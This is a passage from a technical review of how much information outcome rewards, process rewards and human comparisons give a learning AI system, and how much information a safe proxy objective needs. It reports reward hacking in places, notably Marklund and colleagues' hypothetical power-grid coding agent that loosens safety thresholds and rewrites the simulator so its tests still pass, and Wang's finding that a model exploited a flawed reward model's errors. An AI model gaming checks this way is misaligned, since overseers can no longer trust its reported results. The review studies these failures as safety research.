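C compares policies at single steps, and comparing whole trajectories would give a far worse result. Suppose the earlier policy chose between two actions at random in each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If the state records only the step number, the new policy uses each state and action at most twice as often as the earlier one, so C is 2. But the new policy follows its one trajectory about a million times as often as the earlier policy did.

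The fitted rewards could contain errors that cancel in the data but not under the new policy. Jia and colleagues prove a change-of-measure lemma that limits this risk. For example, suppose every trip crosses the same bridge, with two roads leading to it and two leading away, and the data include all four routes. If the learner overrates one road in by 0.2 and underrates the other by 0.2, no error on a road out can cancel both. To get all four totals right, the learner must make the same error on both roads in and the opposite error on both roads out. Such errors don't change which route looks best.

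The proof applies this reasoning to every state that the earlier policy visits often. Given the current state, what happens next doesn't depend on how the learner got there, so the errors before and after that state vary independently. If their sum is always small, each must be nearly constant. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often. So the average squared error in the total is at most about H³C times as large under the new policy as in the data.

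Outcome feedback therefore needs at most polynomially more data than process feedback as episodes get longer, but a polynomial factor can still be large. For 20 steps, H³ is 8,000. This is an upper bound and the actual factor may be much lower, but the theorem does not rule out process feedback being far more efficient in practice.

The result is also weaker for language models. If the state is all the text so far, only one sequence of steps leads to each state. Jia (2026) notes in *On the Sample Complexity of Statistical Learning* that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. In the example with 20 steps, C would be about a million instead of 2.

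### When the total hides the answer

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to learners that choose their own episodes. Its algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after on the order of C·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d is roughly the number of unknown parameters and C is now the best coverage that a single dataset could give for all policies at once. Jia compares this number of episodes with that of a standard algorithm that uses process feedback and finds that they differ by only about a factor of H.

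The algorithm estimates step rewards and future rewards together, and Chen and colleagues show that estimating them one after the other can fail. In their example, the first step gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. A learner that has tried only action 2 has seen totals of 0.39. Those totals would be the same if the first step gave 0 and the second gave 0.38 for action 1 and 0.39 for action 2. If the learner settles on that explanation, it never tries action 1 and gets 0.01 less reward in every episode. Seeing the first step's reward separately would have ruled out that explanation immediately.

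In another of their examples, outcome feedback is exponentially worse than process feedback. The hidden target is one of many directions in a d-dimensional space. The learner picks a direction and gets two rewards. The first is larger the closer the direction is to the target, and the second is smaller by the same amount. The first also includes a bonus for hitting the target exactly. With process feedback, the learner sees each reward, so it can tell how close it is and needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes. With outcome feedback, it sees only the total, where the terms that depend on closeness cancel. The average total is 7/9 for the target and 2/3 for every other direction.

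With 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million directions. If all are equally likely, the first total provides less than a ten-billionth of a bit of information. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, even though each episode has only two steps. This is consistent with their positive result, because no dataset can cover so many options well and C is also enormous. Process feedback avoids the problem because each score is evidence about many directions at once.

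In these papers, the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. But in a proof or a calculation, one bad step can usually make the whole result wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies how much can be learned about an early step in such a process from a final pass or fail. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the signal that distinguishes a good start from a bad one, so at most η^k remains after k steps. For a chip factory with 50 stages, η = 0.85, a starting signal of 0.2 and 10,000 tested wafers, the final test is informative only about roughly the last 47 stages. Testing ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages. Emadi places this case outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues, because coverage gets exponentially worse as the process gets longer.

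This matters less than it seems to, because if a good start and a bad start lead to success almost equally often, correcting the start would hardly raise the pass rate. The early step becomes important if the learner later gets better at the remaining steps, because a good start is then more likely to lead to success. The final result then also provides more information about the early step.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that process feedback needs 6.7 times fewer examples than outcome feedback for a chain of 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps. Both figures equal n/ln n for n steps, so they probably come from a formula, although the paper describes the first as measured. Process feedback also requires a label for every step, so with 20 steps it still needs about three times as many labels as outcome feedback. If people have to write those labels, outcome feedback may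 be cheaper.

### Step-by-step credit from outcomes

Policy-gradient training doesn't solve equations for the value of each step. It makes every step of a successful answer more likely and relies on good steps appearing in successful answers more often. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when this succeeds. In their model, a language model already has a set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. They define the task-advantage ratio as

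P(success | the model uses the skill at this step) / P(success | it doesn't).

Training makes a skill more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. If the correct skills have a clear advantage, the number of training steps needed grows with the square of the answer's length. But suppose a weak model starts a long addition with a proper first step, then makes mistakes in the later steps, so it gets the right answer only 5% of the time, compared with 10% when it guesses. The ratio for the proper step is 0.5, so training removes it. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor starting model can fail in this way even on very simple problems.

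The count of training steps leaves out the attempts needed to find successes, because the model retries each problem until it succeeds. The lock that needs ten correct presses has the best possible ratio, since no sequence with a wrong press opens it. But a learner pressing at random still needs 1,024 attempts on average before it has anything to train on.

A program can also turn outcomes into separate scores for each step. Scores computed from outcomes the learner already has add no bits, by the data-processing inequality. The program can instead restart the model several times from the middle of an answer and count the successes. Each restart gives a new reward that carries up to one bit. If restarts from just before a line succeed 40% of the time and restarts from just after it succeed 10% of the time, that line probably contains a mistake.

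Jia and colleagues prove that a good score for a step is its advantage, the amount by which it changes the expected final reward. Maximising the total of these scores gives the same best policy as maximising the original reward, whichever policy the program uses for the restarts. Scoring each step by the expected final reward can fail, because the learner gets credit for the same future reward at every step. In one of their examples, this scoring loses at least a third of a point when the total reward is at most 1.

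Restarts from the same point tend to succeed or fail together, which limits what they add. Emadi calculates that if their correlation is 0.1, no number of restarts is worth more than ten independent ones. Adding up marks for each correct step is also risky, because a model that gets 99% of its steps right averages 99 points out of 100 on 100-step answers, but only 37% of those answers are free of mistakes.

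### A score for every token

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. The teacher is usually a stronger model. This transfers the teacher's knowledge efficiently, but Hübotter and colleagues point out that no stronger teacher exists when the goal is to go beyond current models.

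Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), uses the same model in both roles. The student answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message. The program then puts that feedback into the model's prompt, along with a successful attempt at the same question if there is one, and calculates how probable each token of the original answer now is. The advantage of a token is

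A = log (probability with the feedback / probability without it).

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, its advantage is −3 in base-2 logarithms, and training makes that token less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In one example, a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n and then receives the comment "Don't include n." The comment changes the probabilities of only a few tokens, around the mistake. Calculating these advantages takes little extra compute because the model doesn't have to write a second answer.

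On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On very hard problems, where the original model had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions.

SDPO has two advantages in these tests. The error messages contain information that a right/wrong reward lacks, and the method makes better use of the feedback it receives. A second experiment, on science questions and tool use, removed the first advantage by giving both methods only right/wrong rewards. SDPO used the model's own successful answers as feedback on its failures. Those answers contain no more information about the target than the attempts and rewards that GRPO also had. SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for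 GRPO, so it made better use of the same kind of evidence.

The gain was less consistent than the average suggests. SDPO beat GRPO in seven of ten combinations of model and subject. About 70% of the total difference comes from one of these, chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. In biology, GRPO did better with both models.

### Learning from the environment without rewards

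*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SELF, a method that trains an agent without a reward, using the responses to its actions, such as the output of a tool. Like SDPO, SELF recalculates the probability of each action after showing the model the response. It also trains the model to predict that response. Thinking Machines Lab's limit of one bit per episode doesn't apply to this kind of learning.

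One test was a simulated shop where the agent handles customer requests. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in four attempts:

| Method | Feedback | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 27.2 | 35.7 |
| SDPO | Responses | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| SDPO | Responses, correct outcomes, success or failure | 22.5 | 30.6 |
| GRPO | Rewards | 33.3 | 39.1 |
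| SELF | Responses | 38.7 | 43.2 |

SELF did better than GRPO without any feedback on whether it had succeeded. Its only information about what counted as success came from the task instructions and what the model had already learned. This approach probably works better for a customer request that states what the customer wants than for a task with a hidden standard of success.

Without the prediction part, the smaller model scored 29.4% instead of 38.7%, even though it still saw the environment's responses. With prediction alone, it scored 20.1%, which is worse than no training, so an agent can learn how a shop's software behaves without learning what to do for a customer.

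More surprisingly, giving SDPO correct outcomes and success labels as extra feedback lowered its score by 7.9 points with one model and 6.2 with the other, leaving both models worse than before training. This information should never hurt an ideal learner, which can always ignore it.

This can happen, for example, when the teacher acts on information the student won't have. Suppose the prize in the eight-box game moves before every episode, and the teacher sees after one episode that it was in box 3, which gives it all 3 bits about that location. The teacher then assigns a high probability to "box 3", and a student that copies it learns to open box 3 in the next episode. That choice is no better than any other, because the old location gives no information about the new one.

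*What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu et al., 2026) compared five sources of feedback for agents, ranging from the immediate response to an action to a complete successful attempt. Longer or more revealing feedback was often less useful than feedback closely tied to the action. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, only two or three of the roughly dozen actions in an episode change anything important, which means much of the feedback is about actions that don't matter.

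In their own method, SERL, the reward determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and the environment's response affects only by how much. Actions that look better in hindsight get a larger boost if the attempt succeeded and a smaller penalty if it failed. The method limits these adjustments and phases them out during training. SERL solved 90.0% of the tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 75.3% for GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 80.1% and 64.1%. GRPO didn't use the responses as a training signal, so part of this gain may come from the extra information. But SERL also beat the other methods that combined rewards with self-distillation, all of which used the same immediate responses.

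### Making the next reward more informative

A learner can also get more bits from ordinary right/wrong rewards by using a curriculum, which chooses problems to suit the learner's current ability. Moving from problems with a 1% pass rate to problems with a 50% pass rate raises the limit on bits per reward about twelvefold, and GRPO wastes far fewer groups of attempts.

However, those bits are about the easier problems, and they help with the hard ones only if the two have something in common. The curriculum also needs a steady supply of new problems, because rewards become less informative again as the model masters the old ones. Finding suitable problems takes further attempts, since their pass rates have to be estimated. Twenty attempts at a problem with a true pass rate of 50% give an estimate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

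Written criticism can have a similar effect without anyone supplying new information. In *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a second model, trained only on final outcomes, learns to comment on each step of the first model's answer. When it finds a mistake, the first model tries again from that step and from several earlier ones, with the comments in its prompt. The grader then checks the new final answers. If a comment is wrong and every new attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the weights don't change.

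The comments contain no information about the target beyond the outcomes and what the second model already knew, but they can change what the first model tries next. If they raise its pass rate on a problem from 0.1% to 10%, the most information the next reward can provide rises from 0.011 to 0.47 bits. Zhang and colleagues report progress on problems that the model had never solved, where GRPO gets no learning signal.

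### What related tasks cost

Getting help from related tasks also takes questions, and Yueksel counts them. Without this help, a learner that must find a 20-bit answer with certainty may need more than a million checks. With 15 well-chosen yes/no answers from related tasks, it needs at most 31 checks, for a total of at most 46 questions. With 19 answers, it needs one check, for a total of 20.

These figures apply when someone can design the related tasks to suit the target. Existing tasks often mix useful information with something irrelevant. Suppose the target consists of two bits, a and b. One task reveals whether a equals an unrelated bit c, and another reveals whether b equals c. Together they show only whether a equals b. To find both bits of the target, the learner has to ask a third question, this one about c. For a broad class of such problems, Yueksel proves that irrelevant bits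 like c account for all the extra questions a learner needs to be certain of the answer.

The order of the questions can also matter. A curriculum usually puts all the related tasks first, but this can require more related questions than checking a likely answer first. Suppose one answer has a probability of 80% and two others have 10% each. A learner that checks the likely answer first needs a related question only if that check fails, so it asks 0.2 related questions on average. A learner that must ask its related questions first, and may then make only one check, needs at least one. If the limit is instead a fixed maximum for each kind of question, and the checks are always correct, asking the related questions first does no harm.

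Richer feedback can get around the limit when checks are unreliable. In one of Yueksel's examples, the answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a check gives the wrong result 10% of the time. Each of two related questions can rule out one of the answers, but fails to do so 10% of the time when it should. A learner allowed one check and one related question is wrong 1% of the time if it checks first and uses the result to choose the question. If it has to ask the question first, it is wrong at least 5% of the time. Asking both questions before the check lowers the error to 1%.

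## How much can feedback tell an AI system about what people want?

Sometimes the hidden target is what a person wants. People find it hard to give an answer a meaningful score, so developers usually ask them which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the AI system to get high scores from it. The system learns from a proxy reward, which may differ from what people want.

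Like any yes/no reward, a comparison provides at most 1 bit. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten options. If all are equally likely, the ranking contains 21.8 bits, and no method is guaranteed to find it in fewer than 22 comparisons. That minimum applies to a person who has a definite ranking and never makes a mistake.

### Random labels and informative labels

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is σ(r_A − r_B). Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time.

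Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds two quantities to this model:

log odds of choosing A = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after considering everything relevant. The slope β measures how strongly the person's choices respond to that difference, and it falls when the difference is hard to notice. The default η covers habits unrelated to that difference, such as favouring the answer on the left.

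Suppose Δ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and there is no default. A careful judge has a slope of 3 and an inattentive one a slope of 0.1:

| | Careful judge | Inattentive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better answer | 95.3% | 52.5% |
| Entropy of one label | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about Δ | 0.72 bits | 0.0018 bits |

Both judges choose A half the time overall, so their labels are equally unpredictable. But nearly all the unpredictability in the inattentive judge's labels is noise. If no comparison provided more than these amounts of information, ranking ten options would take at least 30 labels from the careful judge or about 12,000 from the inattentive one.

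When the slope β is small, the information in a label shrinks in proportion to β², so halving β quadruples the number of labels needed. Xing proves that a learner needs at least 4(1 − 2α)²/(βδ)² labels to find the sign of a gap of size δ with an error rate of at most α. For a 5% error rate, that is 324 labels from the inattentive judge, while one label from the careful judge is enough. The divergence calculation for bandits gives a higher minimum for the inattentive judge, about 530 labels on average.

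An even split between two answers can therefore mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. The second could easily happen when the worse answer is fluent and its error is subtle. A Bradley-Terry model assigns the two answers similar rewards in both cases.

Xing uses Fano's inequality to extend the limit to any finite set of possible reward functions. The limit holds even when the learner chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, so choosing better questions doesn't necessarily help. It depends on the total information in the labels, so a few careful judgments can provide more information than thousands of hasty ones.

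### When more comparisons don't help

With a known slope above zero and a known default, learning from an inattentive judge is slow but possible. If the slope and default are unknown, it can be impossible. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.41. All of these explanations fit equally well:

- A is better by 0.41, the slope is 1 and there is no default.
- A is better by 4.1, the slope is 0.1 and there is no default.
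- B is better by 1, the slope is 1 and a default of 1.41 favours A.

A million more votes would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the explanations for it. Xing proves more generally that if slopes and defaults can differ between pairs without restriction, every possible set of rewards fits any set of choice probabilities. A prior can make some explanations more plausible, but the labels can't correct the prior where it is wrong. Without defaults, the majority choice does show which answer is better, though not by how much.

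A reward model can rank answers incorrectly even when the majority picks the better answer in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives B a score of about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C zero. In such a model, the log odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log odds of A over C. Here they add up to 2.4 instead of 0.4, and the best fit puts B first.

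Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The test used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, excluding ties. Inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per model determined the odds. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The effect is also small. After a correction for sampling noise, using a single score loses only about 0.0013 bits per vote. The votes also combine many people and prompts, which can produce the same pattern without any lack of attention.

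Response times can provide information that labels lack. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target each time. A choice carried 0.33 bits about the gap including its direction, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response times might therefore help to distinguish a close call from a hidden difference, although judging angles is much simpler than judging answers.

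### Differences that no amount of data can reveal

Some ambiguity remains even if the learner knows exactly how people choose and has unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions a learner cannot tell apart using each kind of data. In their setting, the reward for a step can depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

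*Potential shaping* moves reward between steps. It assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for a halfway point and zero elsewhere. The learner gets an extra 9 for arriving there and loses 10 for leaving one step later. Discounted back to the time of arrival, that loss is 9, so the two cancel and the best policy stays the same.

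*Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of one action. Suppose crossing an icy bridge succeeds half the time, with a reward of 1, and ends in a fall half the time, with a reward of −1. Swapping the two rewards leaves the action's average reward at zero. An expert who maximises expected reward would behave the same in both cases, so watching the expert can't reveal whether falling is good or bad.

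The table shows what remains unknown with unlimited data. "Logistic errors" means that mistakes follow the logistic function with a known, constant slope:

| Data | What the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The policy of an expert who makes logistic errors | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons of parts of episodes, with logistic errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
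| Comparisons of whole episodes, with logistic errors | Potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, and rewards for steps that can never occur |
| Comparisons of parts of episodes, without errors | At least the scale of the rewards and rewards for impossible steps, and more in some environments |

Comparisons with errors can reveal more than comparisons without them. Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to partial recovery, and partial recovery to none. One treatment always gives partial recovery, and another gives full recovery half the time and none otherwise. The order of the outcomes alone doesn't settle which treatment is better. But if the patient chooses partial recovery over none 88% of the time and full over partial 73% of the time, the gaps in value are 2 and 1. If no recovery is worth 0, partial recovery is worth 2 and full recovery 3. The second treatment is then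 worth 1.5 on average, so the first is better.

This calculation requires the same slope in both comparisons. If the patient found one comparison harder to think about, the calculated gaps would be wrong. Varying attention can destroy the extra information that Skalse and colleagues find in noisy choices.

Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to find the best policy, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards or on how potential shaping has distributed them over time. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the kinds of data they studied are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, as the example of the two treatments shows.

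The ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. If someone clears the ice from the bridge, crossing always succeeds and its true reward is 1, but a learner that had swapped the two rewards expects −1 and stays away. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the transition probabilities change, redistribution can give an action any average reward in the new environment. This affects rewards inferred from an expert's policy. Comparisons of actual outcomes can avoid the problem, because they distinguish a successful crossing from a fall. Demonstrations from several environments can also help, because fewer reward functions explain behaviour on both the icy and the clear bridge than on just one of them.

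### A limit on the person giving feedback

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) attributes the limit to the person giving the feedback. What the person truly wants, U, leads to an internal judgment, H, which leads to the feedback, Y. By the data-processing inequality, Y can't contain more information about U than H does. Forming the judgment and expressing it each have a limited capacity, and the smaller of the two, C, limits how much information about U can reach Y.

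Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and any answer that suits one is wrong for all the others. Fano's inequality then applies, with the capacity C in place of the information in the history. With 1,024 targets and a capacity of 4 bits, the error rate is at least 50%. Reducing it to 10% would require a capacity of at least 8 bits, or at least 17 bits with about a million targets. Cao concludes that more labels can't overcome this limit, because it depends only on C and M.

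That conclusion is too broad. In the proof, each piece of feedback concerns a new target. If someone reconsiders the same unchanged wishes ten times, the feedback could provide up to 40 bits in total. The limit holds when every request has its own target and the person comments on it only once. It also holds if the person forms one mistaken judgment and keeps repeating it, since all the labels then depend on U through the same H. In that case, asking the same question again would not help, but asking another person or allowing more time to think would.

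Cao pairs the lower limit on error with an upper limit from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's error on new cases by its training error plus a penalty for how much it has learned from the data. The largest penalty his argument allows is at least √(C/2), with C in nats, which exceeds 1 when C is above 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the upper limit at 4 bits excludes no possible error rate.

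### How many bits a safe objective needs

Errors in a proxy reward may matter more when a very capable system optimizes it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information the proxy must contain to be safe in that case.

A designer has a true reward function r*, which gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends a message M of k bits, such as a set of comparisons or a program, and the agent constructs a proxy reward r̂ from it. This gives the chain

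r* → M → r̂.

By the data-processing inequality, r̂ contains no more information about r* than the message does, so k ≥ I(r*; r̂). If the message's length can vary, the lower bound on its average length is slightly smaller, about 989 bits for a proxy with 1,000 bits of information. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

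Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of r*. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to r*. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume that V̄ is non-negative but well below V₀, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. The threshold must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the random goal.

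Their main theorem concerns agents that avoid catastrophe, so that their expected true reward is at least V†. It has two further conditions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The true reward function is independent of which probability distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about.

Under these conditions,

I(r*; r̂) ≥ d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2) / p.

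Here d is the divergence between two yes/no events, as in the bandit calculations. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent trying to bring it about will succeed. The highest of these probabilities is p.

A simple case shows why the theorem divides by p. Suppose the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. One outcome in 100 is safe, and the designer wants the agent to reach a safe one 90% of the time. For a single group, this takes at least d(0.9, 0.01), or about 5.5 bits. But any group could be the reachable one, so the proxy needs a good choice in all of them, which takes about 5,500 bits in total.

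Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but can't list every possible trick in advance.

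### Less capability, better results

An agent with a poor proxy can still be useful if it doesn't optimize too hard. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ · (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀).

P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and λ sets how strongly the agent optimizes. The divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to another policy, so the agent can only choose among policies that seemed equally good beforehand.

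A theorem called "Goldilocks' Law" states that, for any positive number of bits K, there is some proxy with at most K bits and some λ for which the agent does better than V₀, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value. Suppose an agent has only two such policies, and one of them earns 0.1 more than the other. A proxy that favours the better one 60% of the time contains only 0.03 bits of information about which policy is better, but following it earns 0.01 more on average than choosing at random.

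The theorem does not guarantee a large gain or a way to find the right λ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves an upper limit on how much a policy can gain from a given number of error-free comparisons while staying within a given divergence from its starting point. The limit applies no matter how the developer fits the proxy.

### Do the conditions describe real training?

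The size of the main limit depends heavily on the values of its inputs. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and a capable agent can reach any given outcome with a probability of at most one in a million. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, which would take at least 3.2 million comparisons from the careful judge, a large but feasible number.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far higher numbers because describing one outcome could take terabytes, and the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the factor d depends on how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and that can take far fewer bits than a full description. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying one takes about 20 bits, however long its description. The terabyte estimate requires safe outcomes to be vastly rarer than that, even among those the agent can bring about.

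The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic, because it implies that learning a blackout on Monday is bad reveals nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula is the same, except that p is the highest probability of reaching any group. They argue that grouping probably won't reduce the required information much, because similar outcomes tend to be similarly hard to reach.

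This is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. A group such as "the power stays on and the safety systems remain intact" includes an enormous number of outcomes, and a capable agent could usually reach at least one of them. If it has a 50% chance of reaching one, the minimum in the example drops from 2.3 million bits to 4.7 bits. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends largely on whether human preferences divide the world into a few broad groups or very many narrow ones.

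Prior knowledge of human concepts can further reduce the number of bits needed. A language model trained on text about power grids, accidents and complaints doesn't need a separate label for every kind of blackout. A short instruction can pick out a concept that would take millions of examples to define without that knowledge. The training text also contains information about what people want, so the designer has to add far fewer bits. This is true whether the text is counted as part of the prior, which reduces the remaining uncertainty, or as part of the message, which makes the message much longer.

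This reply is a strong answer to the claim that designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information, but it doesn't show that the agent will use what it knows. A model may accurately predict that people would object to an action and still take it, because its training rewarded something else. The theorem concerns the information in the proxy that the agent maximises, so knowledge elsewhere in the model counts only if it affects that proxy.

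The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In the case with 1,000 groups, a designer who could wait until the agent knew which group was reachable would need to supply only about 5.5 bits instead of 5,500. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences while the agent acts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies a method that uses preferences to correct a flawed proxy, and proves that its regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. This guarantee is reassuring when mistakes are reversible, but later corrections come too late if the first bad policy causes a disaster.

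Real systems also don't maximise their proxy perfectly. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point, stop training early and then freeze the weights. Marklund and colleagues note that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective, though it may behave as if it were, and they leave open when such a system is safe. The theorem is best read as a warning about a very capable agent with a fixed goal based on outcomes. Current training differs from that case in several ways.

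### Paying for better feedback

Quick ratings are cheap, but they may reward confidence or length and reveal nothing about what people would want on reflection. A developer can pay for better evidence. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) studies a learner that sees a free proxy and can pay for two other kinds of feedback. An audit reveals a hidden fact that affects the result, and a verification reveals whether the result was good.

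Some verification may be unavoidable. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same ratings and audit findings, but every result that is good in one is bad in the other. Wang proves that a learner that never verifies a result has, in at least one of these worlds, at least a 50% chance of ending up with a policy that succeeds no more than half the time. More ratings can't help, because they are the same in both worlds.

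Once the learner knows what counts as success, audits can be much more efficient. In one of Wang's models, the right action depends on k hidden events, and each event depends on one of many early reports. Suppose there are three events and 32 reports, and each event matches its report 80% of the time. The learner knows which reports predict two of the events and has to find the one that predicts the third among the remaining 30.

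An audit of the third event can provide at most 0.52 bits about which report predicts it, while a verification without audits can provide at most 0.067 bits because its result also depends on the other two events. In general, the limits are γ² nats for an audit and γ²ᵏ nats for a verification that depends on k events, where γ measures how closely each event follows its report, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect match. In this example, γ is 0.6 and k is 3.

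The proxy reveals nothing in this model, so the learner has to pay for every bit. Wang proves that the average cost is at least

(¾ ln L − ln 2) / (most information per unit of cost),

where L is the number of candidate reports and information is in nats. This applies to any learner that has at least a 75% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy. In Wang's experiments, an episode costs 0.01, an audit 0.1 and a verification 1. At these prices, the minimum for the example is about 0.57 with audits and 40 with verifications alone. An audit would have to cost about 7.8 before a verification gave more information for the money.

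The difference grows exponentially with the number of events, but only because the required accuracy also becomes stricter. With many unreliable events, even the best policy that relies on the reports succeeds only slightly more than half the time, so a learner that accepted a fixed small loss could guess at random. The model also assumes that the designer knows which hidden events to audit, though for human preferences, finding the right question to ask may be the harder part.

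Wang also tested how much verification a language model needs when it trains on arithmetic with a flawed reward model. Training on the reward model alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 32%, because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Wang then verified a random 5% of the answers. For each of these, the training program took the difference between the true result and a predicted score, multiplied it by 20 and added it to that score. The other 95% kept their predicted scores. The resulting rewards equal the true rewards on average, even when the predictions are wrong. Accuracy rose to 98%, the same as when Wang verified every answer.
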